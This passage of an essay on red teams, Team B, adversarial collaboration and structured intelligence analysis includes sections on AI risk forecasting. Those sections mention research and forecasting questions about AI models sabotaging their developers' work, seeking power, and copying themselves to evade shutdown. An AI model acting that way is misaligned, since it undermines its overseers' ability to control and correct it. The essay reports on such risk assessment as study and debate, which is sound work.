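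These faults do not explain why Blue's staff failed to expect an attack. An intelligence assessment dated 15 July had noted that Red's training was consistent with a nearly simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship or group of ships. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. Bell had sensed what was coming, but Cash admitted that the intelligence system under test had "obviously" failed. The system was supposed to reveal the enemy's plans, so Red had found a real weakness in the concept.

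Kernan could have kept this finding and still held his landing by letting Red and Blue fight the simulated war to its end while the troops practised separately. Because the command combined the simulation with the live exercise, it could not learn whether Blue would have won the later battles against an enemy free to respond. Kernan said afterwards that he would prefer to test such concepts in simulation, where operators can stop, reset and try again.

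The game still had some effect. Bell became an advocate of red teaming and estimates that he later ordered at least 20 red teams. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders but never received feedback. The report became public in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested its release, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

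### Lessons without a control group

Van Riper's experience suggests that a red team needs referees who don't work for the people whose plan it is attacking. The sponsor should also write down beforehand what result would count against the plan. The sponsor can still reverse a loss during the exercise, as by refloating the fleet, but will find it harder to claim afterwards that the plan succeeded.

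This is sensible advice, but it comes from a few cases that people remember because they were dramatic. Nobody can rerun Millennium Challenge without its red team, or Obama's decision without the sceptics. Zenko's recommendations also rest on interviews and case studies, and he now does this work for clients at a consultancy (Zenko, 2025, *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*). The experiments on devil's advocates are controlled, but they mostly test short discussions, whereas a red team may have weeks and access to secret files.

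The Defense Science Board (2003), which reviewed the results of Millennium Challenge but not its design, wanted "aggressive and competent Red Teams" at every step of such work. It also warned that human behaviour makes the variables in military experiments very hard to control. An army that runs dozens of staff exercises a year might still be able to run a small trial by assigning red teams to half of them at random, then having outside referees test all the plans against the same opponent.

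### When the red team thinks like its own side

The main objection to a red team that plays the adversary is that it may only reproduce its own side's ideas about that adversary. Assuming that other people reason as you would is called mirror-imaging. Van Riper caught Blue doing this when the game's controllers assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped the assumption only after detailed briefings on how Van Riper's character commanded his forces.

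Van Riper was an American Marine, so his success shows what a clever American might do with a Gulf state's weapons. A real commander there might have been more cautious, or might have had a plan that no Marine would think of. Kernan told him that the opposing force would never have done what he did. The challenge was fair, but a sponsor can use it to reject any move he dislikes. Both sides should have to support such claims with evidence, such as the adversary's doctrine, speeches or past behaviour. Van Riper had some support on chemical weapons, because his character's profile included a willingness to use them if Blue invaded.

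The usual reply to the objection is to choose better players. A red team can recruit specialists on the country and people who trained in its institutions, and it can read what the country's officials write for each other in their own language. A former student of a foreign staff college knows which ideas help or end a career there. In the Pentagon's Sigma war games of the 1960s, organisers chose players for their knowledge of the people they represented. They also sometimes divided Red into separate teams for North Vietnam, the Viet Cong, China and the Soviet Union, which made it harder to treat the enemy as a single actor.

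The U.S. Army's handbook includes an exercise called Four Ways of Seeing, in which a team writes down how each side sees itself and the other. The most useful of the four answers is often how the adversary sees us, since a move we consider defensive may look to them like preparation for an attack.

Expertise helps a red team but does not guarantee its independence. Israel's specialists on Egypt shared the mistaken concept in 1973. Exiles may have outdated knowledge or want to see their former government overthrown. People with close ties to the adversary's country also often have trouble getting security clearance, so the players who know it best may be unable to see the secret evidence. An agency could let them play the adversary using public sources, then have cleared analysts compare their moves with the classified reports.

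An agency can also check whether its red team understands the adversary before relying on the team in a crisis. It could ask both the red team and its regular analysts to predict smaller decisions by the adversary's government over the next six months, such as how it will respond to a naval exercise or whom it will promote. If the red team's forecasts are no better than the analysts', the team may still be good at finding flaws in a plan, but the agency has little reason to trust its portrayal of the adversary.

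## Rival teams and commissioned counter-reports

In a rival-team exercise, the challengers must commit to an assessment of their own, whereas a red team can finish its work by finding a weakness. A red team that sinks a fleet in a war game, for example, doesn't have to estimate how likely a real enemy is to try. A counter-report, which is commissioned to make the strongest case against an existing assessment, must also offer an alternative, but it doesn't have to give the other side equal weight.

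In 1976 the CIA set up a rival-team exercise on Soviet nuclear forces but gave the challengers, known as Team B, instructions better suited to a counter-report. Much of the dispute about Team B comes from mixing the two methods.

### How the CIA chose Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, retired officers and other prominent outsiders, thought the official estimates were understating the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. CIA director William Colby, who had wanted a challenge mechanism of his own after the 1973 war, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

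The analysts already working on that year's estimate became Team A. Three outside panels, all called Team B, studied the same data on missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives became famous, and "Team B" now usually means that panel alone.

Its leader was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recounts that the CIA approached two other people first. He asked whether he should judge between views or argue for one, and officials told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could. He took two members from the agency's list and proposed others, including Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

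Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's question was tilted the same way. It was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies had estimated, and nobody set up a team to ask whether they were less ambitious.

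The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate wrongly assumed that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their library of documents would not be complete until the following Monday. The team had settled on a main criticism very early, although Pipes later denied that it had reached its conclusions before it saw the evidence, and some members knew the earlier estimates from their government jobs.

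### What Team B claimed

Team B mainly accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging. It argued that they saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet leaders did too, so they interpreted each new Soviet missile as a deterrent. Team B looked instead at Soviet history, military writings and the full range of weapons programmes. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority over the United States, and ultimately sought world dominance. It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

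The team had twelve weeks and admitted that this was too short. It described the Soviet Union's ambitions but did not try to judge whether the Soviets would achieve them.

Some of its claims were specific enough to check.

| Team B in 1976 | What became clear later |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 in 1984 |
| The civilian economy was unlikely to constrain Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet weapons purchases were almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |
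| Mobile missile-defence equipment and existing anti-aircraft missiles could together provide a significant defence against missiles | No such defence appeared |
| The official estimates of the 1960s had badly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up | Correct |

Its reasoning about submarines was weaker than any of these forecasts. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had found no working system in service. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. A generation later, analysts made the same mistake about Iraq's weapons, treating a lack of evidence as a possible sign of concealment.

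The claim about winning a nuclear war is harder to check because it concerns what people believed. Soviet military writers discussed how to fight such a war, and Soviet planners prepared for one. But in the early 1990s, former Soviet officers and defence officials told a Pentagon contractor that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and wanted to avoid it. One general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev was visibly frightened during a 1972 exercise in which he had to order a missile launch. Team B seems to have mistaken preparations to fight a nuclear war for confidence about winning one.

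The physicist Pavel Podvig also disputes the fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's in a surprise attack. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), he argues that the result of such an attack would have been highly uncertain and that the United States would have kept a formidable deterrent. The theoretical ability to carry out the attack would therefore probably have brought Moscow no tangible political gains.

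### The leaks and the campaign

The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. The agency sent junior analysts to debate generals, professors and former senior officials, and by Pipes's account a question left one analyst speechless. The Senate committee later called this a needless mismatch. It found much more two-way discussion between the analysts and the two technical panels, and thought those panels more useful.

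A constructive discussion can still produce a wrong answer. The accuracy panel said that Soviet guidance instruments were better than officially estimated. In the mid-1980s the CIA concluded that it had overestimated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main missiles the panel had studied.

People who took part disagree about how much Team B changed the estimate. Pipes listened "with mounting disbelief" in December as Team A presented a version that agreed with him on every essential point. The official who had run the estimate wrote to the magazine that published Pipes's article that the agencies had been growing more concerned for several years, mainly because evidence of new Soviet weapons kept accumulating. He said they had accepted some of the panels' points but not their more extreme views. The committee also rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the estimate.

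Team B had a clearer influence on public debate. The Boston Globe described the exercise on 20 October, before it was finished, and The New York Times put it on the front page on 26 December, after Bush and Pipes had talked to its reporter. The committee could not establish who was behind the leaks. The team's minutes show that in early December Pipes was discussing how to get the report to a wide audience, including by publishing articles that left out the secret material.

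Pipes, Nitze and another panel member, William Van Cleave, also had leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending and against the SALT II arms treaty. Pipes counted nearly thirty of the Committee's members among Ronald Reagan's first senior appointments. The public heard about the secret panel's findings, but its report, including a description on the third page of how the CIA had chosen the panel, remained classified until 1992.

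### The case for Team B and the case against it

The best evidence for Pipes comes from the agencies themselves. In an official estimate in 1964, they saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of long-range missiles, and within about five years it had done so. In February 1977 a staff unit reviewed Team B's criticisms against the estimates written since 1960. Its draft, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), describes Team B's alternative view as "asserted, not documented". But it upholds the charge of mirror-imaging and agrees that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. It rejects the suggestion that analysts had shaded their judgements in the estimates to suit government policy.

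Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection of Team B's members. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been too low, it made sense to choose people who had always thought they were too low. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified continue to distort American assessments of adversaries.

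Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did, and that any agency could already record a dissent. Anne Cahn, an arms control specialist who sued the CIA to get the documents released, made a stronger argument by comparing Team B's claims about weapons with what the Soviet Union later built. She found that the team had assumed the worst almost everywhere. If its members had understood the Soviet Union better than the CIA did, some of their errors should have been underestimates.

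Whether a one-sided team helps depends on which way the official estimate is wrong. Suppose that forecasts of Soviet bombers are always off by 100, and that Team B always persuades the estimators to add 50. A forecast that was too low is now off by only 50, while one that was too high is off by 150. If 80 per cent of the forecasts were too low, the average error falls to

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 70.

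If only 20 per cent were too low, the average error would rise to 130. Moynihan's argument therefore works as long as past errors are a good guide to present ones.

By 1976, when Team B was pushing the estimates up, they had already become too high. A CIA review in 1989 found that nearly every major estimate since 1974 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had heard a warning about this. At a meeting on 9 September, one participant, whose name the censors removed, said that periods of underestimation tended to follow periods of overestimation, which implied that the error could change direction again.

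### The Rumsfeld Commission

In November 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated that over the next fifteen years no new country would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress thought the estimate complacent, and critics noted that it left out Alaska and Hawaii. Congress set up a commission of nine outsiders under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, to make its own assessment.

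The commission reported on 15 July 1998. It concluded unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each build a missile able to hit the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within about ten. It added that the United States might not know when they had decided. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence, and the launch seemed to support the commission's warning.

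The commission's forecasts look less impressive now. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. Iran had still not tested one 25 years after the report, and in 2003 American forces found that Iraq was nowhere near having one. The commission had been set up to challenge the agencies' fifteen-year forecast, which ended in 2010 without any new country having such a missile.

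None of this proves the commission wrong, though. It said what these countries could do after making a decision, and Iran may never have made one. A government can use such a warning to plan for the worst, but nobody can judge its accuracy as a forecast.

The commission's report is also evidence that Team B's membership does not fully explain its conclusions. Republican leaders nominated six of the nine commissioners, but Democratic leaders nominated the other three, including Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence plans. Garwin signed the report, then objected when politicians cited it as support for a national missile defence. Balanced membership does little good if the question allows error in only one direction. This panel was more varied than Team B but still reached an alarming conclusion, probably because Congress had asked about threats and the commission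 answered in terms of what was possible.

### A better way to choose challengers

The Senate committee recommended that future panels be broadly representative. That would have prevented the worst of Team B's bias, but such a panel may simply negotiate a compromise. Senator Malcolm Wallop wanted separate teams that would each make the best case they could. His proposal keeps the sincere disagreement that researchers have found valuable in experiments, and it needs only the added condition that the teams start on different sides of the official view.

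In 1976 that would have meant a third team, perhaps led by someone who thought the Soviet economy was too weak to sustain the build-up. A judge with no stake in the estimate would then have decided which team had the better case. Suppose the judge moves the forecast by 50 in the right direction 70 per cent of the time, and by 50 in the wrong direction otherwise. The average error in the earlier example falls from 100 to 80, whether the forecasts started too high or too low. If the judge does no better than a coin toss, the average error stays at 100. The whole benefit comes from the judge's accuracy, so a sponsor should spend at least as much effort on choosing the judge as on choosing the teams.

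Each team should also make forecasts with dates and probabilities. Team B's figure of 500 bombers was useful because it could eventually be shown to be wrong. Its statement that Soviet leaders wanted the greatest attainable superiority would have fitted almost any number of bombers. Team B itself recommended a similar check, in which every major estimate would include a review of how the previous two to ten years of estimates had fared, written by analysts who had not produced them.

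This rule has drawbacks. Looking for a team on each side can give a fringe view more prominence than it deserves, and forecasts about the next decade won't settle a decision due next month. Teams can make some shorter-term forecasts, such as how many bombers a factory will deliver this year, but a team can forecast those well and still misjudge what the bombers are for. Adversarial collaboration avoids some of these problems but requires the opponents to cooperate.

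### Paying for criticism of AI forecasts

Private funders have tried versions of the counter-report on AI risk. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote a long report on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He broke the argument into six premises and multiplied their probabilities, which gave about a 5 per cent chance of this happening by 2070. The foundation asked for outside reviews and published them with the reviewers' estimates, which ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

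Unlike the organisers of Team B, Open Philanthropy chose critics on both sides, and readers could see which premises the critics disputed. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but AI was advancing quickly, so the reviews may have had little influence on the change.

The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, went further in September 2022. It published its probabilities for when AGI would arrive and whether it would end in catastrophe, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved them far enough in either direction. This was a good design because the fund said in advance what would count as changing its mind and offered as much for reassuring arguments as for alarming ones. The exchange collapsed in November, before the fund had awarded the main prizes.

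Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Most argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than many people in the field believed. One pointed out that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected AGI within thirty years. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and had rewarded some for stating a view clearly. They announced no new probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contest changed the foundation's views.

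In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* and offered bounties for finding errors and for writing alternative scenarios. That June a pseudonymous physicist published a detailed critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. The group conceded some of the points, and in December it released a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the previous one had. It attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The criticism may also have contributed, though the later date is not necessarily more accurate.

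Companies have also begun to ask for outside reviews. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a very low risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, together with a review by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. Because both documents were published, readers could compare them, which they could not do with Team B. But METR was checking Anthropic's case, and nobody had commissioned a second team to make its own estimate of the risk from the same evidence.

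## Adversarial collaboration between opposed experts

In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents have to agree on what evidence would settle the question before they start their joint study. An outside reviewer can criticise a report without reaching such an agreement with its authors.

### Kahneman's protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote rules for such projects as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a version that they had revised after trying it on a dispute of their own. The main steps are these:

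1. The opponents agree on what they dispute. If they are far apart, they appoint an arbiter, a colleague both sides trust, to run the study and settle arguments about it.
2. They design a first test together and look for results that would change their minds, at least to some extent.
3. Each side says how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter records this, so that nobody can misremember it later.
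4. Everyone accepts that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
5. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
6. All of them sign a single article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, within a length agreed beforehand.

The article called this a new method. A few months later, an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that the psychologist Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

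Mellers and colleagues tested a dispute about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is outspoken and cares about social justice. In earlier studies, most people had rated "bank teller and active feminist" a more probable description of her than "bank teller". It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled their picture of each group. Ralph Hertwig thought that in some versions of the problem people misread the word "and", which can also add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which rules out that reading. Hertwig predicted that this would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

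Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. The table gives their average answers.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students also estimated one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no other categories (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five other categories (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

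Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments. Hertwig's held in the second, a result that Kahneman wrote "came as a complete surprise to me". Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes stop relying on resemblance. They still disagreed about why the extra categories mattered, but they had a narrower question and several ideas for testing it.

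Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The error appeared again with Linda, and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation, but the error did not appear with a second character, James.

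### A dispute about money and happiness

Kahneman's last well-known adversarial collaboration came closer to settling the dispute. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked 33,391 working adults at random moments how they felt, reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000.

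Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, looked for both patterns in Killingsworth's data, with Mellers again as facilitator. They suspected that happiness levelled off only among unhappy people, and they took the expected threshold, about $100,000 after inflation, from the 2010 study. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, happiness rose with income up to that threshold and hardly at all beyond it. Among everyone else it kept rising, and among the happiest people it rose faster.

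They also worked out why each study had gone wrong. The 2010 survey used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Most well-off people gave the happy answer to nearly all of them, so the survey measured unhappiness but could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth had a better scale but had looked only at averages, which hid the unhappy minority.

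This collaboration had several advantages. Both men accepted that the other's results were valid, they agreed on which measure was better, and the data they needed already existed. Even so, the paper's subtitle, "A conflict resolved", slightly overstates the outcome, because two opponents can agree on an answer that other specialists still dispute. Deaton did not take part, and the three researchers warn readers not to assume that he endorses the paper. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they assumed the $100,000 threshold instead of estimating it from the new data.

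Adversarial collaborations rarely make anyone give up a theory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side. Almost all said they would do it again, but everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and people whose collaborations had collapsed might have been less enthusiastic.

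### Eight weeks on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, used the method on the much harder question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they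 also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussions had less effect than even these small changes suggest. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded.

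Each camp could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Their very long-run forecasts were also similar. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm within a thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the median concerned participant. Much of the dispute was about when AI would become dangerous rather than whether it would. The concerned camp expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

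### The cruxes they found

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all closing by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe by 2100.

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent.

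The report works through the effect on two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer was yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If the answer was no, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their forecasts gives a "yes" a 22 per cent chance, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

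0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

One of the best questions that 22 people found in two months would therefore narrow a 23-point disagreement by about one point. Nearly all of that would come from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happened.

Other questions would drive the camps further apart. If by 2030 at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 per cent. The median sceptic's would not change, because the sceptics did not trust those researchers' judgement. For each camp, the most informative question closing by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

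Most of the questions are still open, but AI has already advanced faster than many forecasters expected. The institute recruited the sceptics from an earlier tournament, in which superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress.

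In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20 per cent. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which fits at least the spirit of the question. This has done little to settle the argument about catastrophe. The sceptics had said that a "yes" would raise their median estimate of the risk only to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned camp's median would have dropped slightly. On the METR question, a "no" would do most to bring the camps together, but it cannot be confirmed before the end of 2030.

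### Common ground on the next few years

Some opponents have tried writing down what they agree on before looking for a way to test their disagreement. In April 2025, *AI 2027* described AI advancing rapidly once it automates AI research. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

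*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought that in 2029 it might still fail at chores such as booking a flight. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, and thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. On policy, they agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, that AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous.

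They disagreed about what happens once AI can do most AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would still have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. The statement contains no test of this, but the two sides said they were working together on measures that could show which future was approaching.

Agreement between opponents is usually better evidence than agreement among allies, but opponents can still share a mistake. All the authors expected that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". Within a year of the statement, AI systems were proving long-open mathematical conjectures. People guided some of that work, and the authors may not have had mathematics in mind, but the prediction already looks too cautious.

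### Why the disagreement survives

Killingsworth and Kahneman could test their explanation on existing data. People who disagree about AI in 2100 have to rely on earlier signs, and they may disagree about what those signs mean. Some of the institute's participants thought very rapid economic growth would show that people could control powerful AI. Others, including some in the same camp, thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

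People with different starting assumptions can continue to disagree even when they agree on what the evidence means. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 25 per cent. They then see a warning sign that both consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first person's odds go from 1 in 999 to 10 in 999, or about 1 per cent. The second's go from 1 in 3 to 10 in 3, or about 77 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76.

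In the AI risk project, the two sides started from different assumptions about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Participants described each other's arguments accurately but still did not find them convincing. This contrasts with the suggestion in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that continues Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

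Opponents who look for a test they both accept may also end up with a clear result about something neither side considers very important. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that experiments for which every theory has a prediction may concern only a peripheral point.

### A design for one claim about China

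The race argument often relies on the claim that China's government would pursue AGI at full speed even if the United States slowed. An adversarial collaboration could test this claim. One side might include American defence officials and AI company staff who believe it. The other might include China specialists who think China's pace depends heavily on that of the United States. The arbiter should have no stake in American AI policy and be able to read Chinese government documents.

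They would first have to define the claim. "Slowed" could mean that the US government caps the country's largest AI training runs for at least six months. "Full speed" could mean that Beijing does nothing to hold back its developers and keeps giving them all the chips and money it can. Suppose the full-speed side gives the claim an 85 per cent chance and the responsive side gives it 30 per cent.

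Each side then records its forecasts on four cruxes. All the figures here are invented to show the method.

| Question | Closes | Full-speed side | Responsive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China's central government announce a programme with AGI as its stated goal and at least 100 billion yuan of state money? | 31 December 2027 | 55% | 20% |
| Will a Chinese regulator publicly delay an advanced model because people might lose control of it? | 30 June 2028 | 10% | 35% |
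| Will China publicly offer to let foreign inspectors verify limits on its largest training runs? | 31 December 2028 | 5% | 15% |
| If a six-month US cap begins by the end of 2028, will the computing power of China's largest training run grow at least as fast in the following year as in the year before? | 31 December 2029 | 80% | 35% |

The arbiter would write down beforehand which documents and estimates count as evidence for each answer. If the United States does not impose a cap, the fourth question is void.

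The sides also record how each answer would change their view of the main claim. On the second question, the full-speed side might say that its 85 per cent would fall to 58 if a regulator stepped in and rise to 88 if none did. The arbiter can check that these numbers are consistent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the current one:

0.10 × 58 + 0.90 × 88 = 85.

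The responsive side might say that its 30 per cent would fall to 17 if a regulator stepped in and rise to 37 if none did. These figures also pass the check, given its 35 per cent forecast that a regulator will step in. The gap between the sides, now 55 points, would shrink to 41 if a regulator stepped in and to 51 if none did. This question would therefore bring the sides closer whatever the answer, which the METR question could not do for Blake and Yael.

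For scoring, the arbiter can use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Suppose that China announces no AGI programme, a regulator does delay a model, China makes no offer of inspections, and the fourth question is void. The full-speed side's average is

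(0.55² + 0.90² + 0.05²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.37,

and the responsive side's is

(0.20² + 0.65² + 0.15²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16.

The responsive side has forecast better, but most of its lead comes from one surprising decision by a regulator. Three questions are too few to show whose judgement is more reliable, so the sides should add a dozen smaller ones that close sooner. The score also does not show whether the main claim is true. To address that question, each side has to revise its estimate as it promised or publish its reasons for not doing so.

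Only the fourth question comes close to testing the claim directly, and it will probably be void. If American leaders believe the race argument and refuse to slow down, they will never see how China would have responded to a slowdown. The first three questions can show what China does while the United States is racing, but a large Chinese programme in 2027 might be a reaction to American efforts.

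Even a cap might not give a clear answer. Chinese developers learn from American models, so their progress could slow because they had less to copy, whatever their government wanted. They could also use the same computing power more efficiently, so the size of their training runs would understate their effort. The two sides should agree in advance on how to interpret both possibilities, because after an American slowdown each would be tempted to choose the explanation that fit its own view.

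## Do structured techniques improve intelligence analysis?

Structured analytic techniques have been official policy in American intelligence since 2004. But when RAND researchers interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made.

### How often analysts use them

In their own count, Artner and colleagues found explicit use of a structured technique in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council papers, and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. In total, that is 18 of 63, or 29 per cent. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but almost all the CIA assessments had a note describing the research design.

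Their finding that these papers covered a wider range of outcomes is less impressive than it sounds, because ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which require an analyst to cover several outcomes. One CIA paper presented a Team A/Team B exercise without making clear whether the two teams really disagreed or were only playing roles.

Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. One in three never used the techniques. Use was related to training and to how valuable analysts thought the techniques were, but not to time pressure. This is surprising because nearly everyone RAND interviewed said many analysts found them too time-consuming. Lack of time may be partly an excuse, or Coulthart's agency may have been unusual.

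Coulthart also reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three of twelve core techniques: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. But some of his findings contradict the usual instructions for using them. Working face to face made people less creative, which fits other research showing that people who write down ideas alone and then pool them produce more ideas than the same number of people talking together. Weighing the evidence also seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, the central rule of the analysis of competing hypotheses. Researchers have since tested that technique much more thoroughly, with mostly disappointing results.

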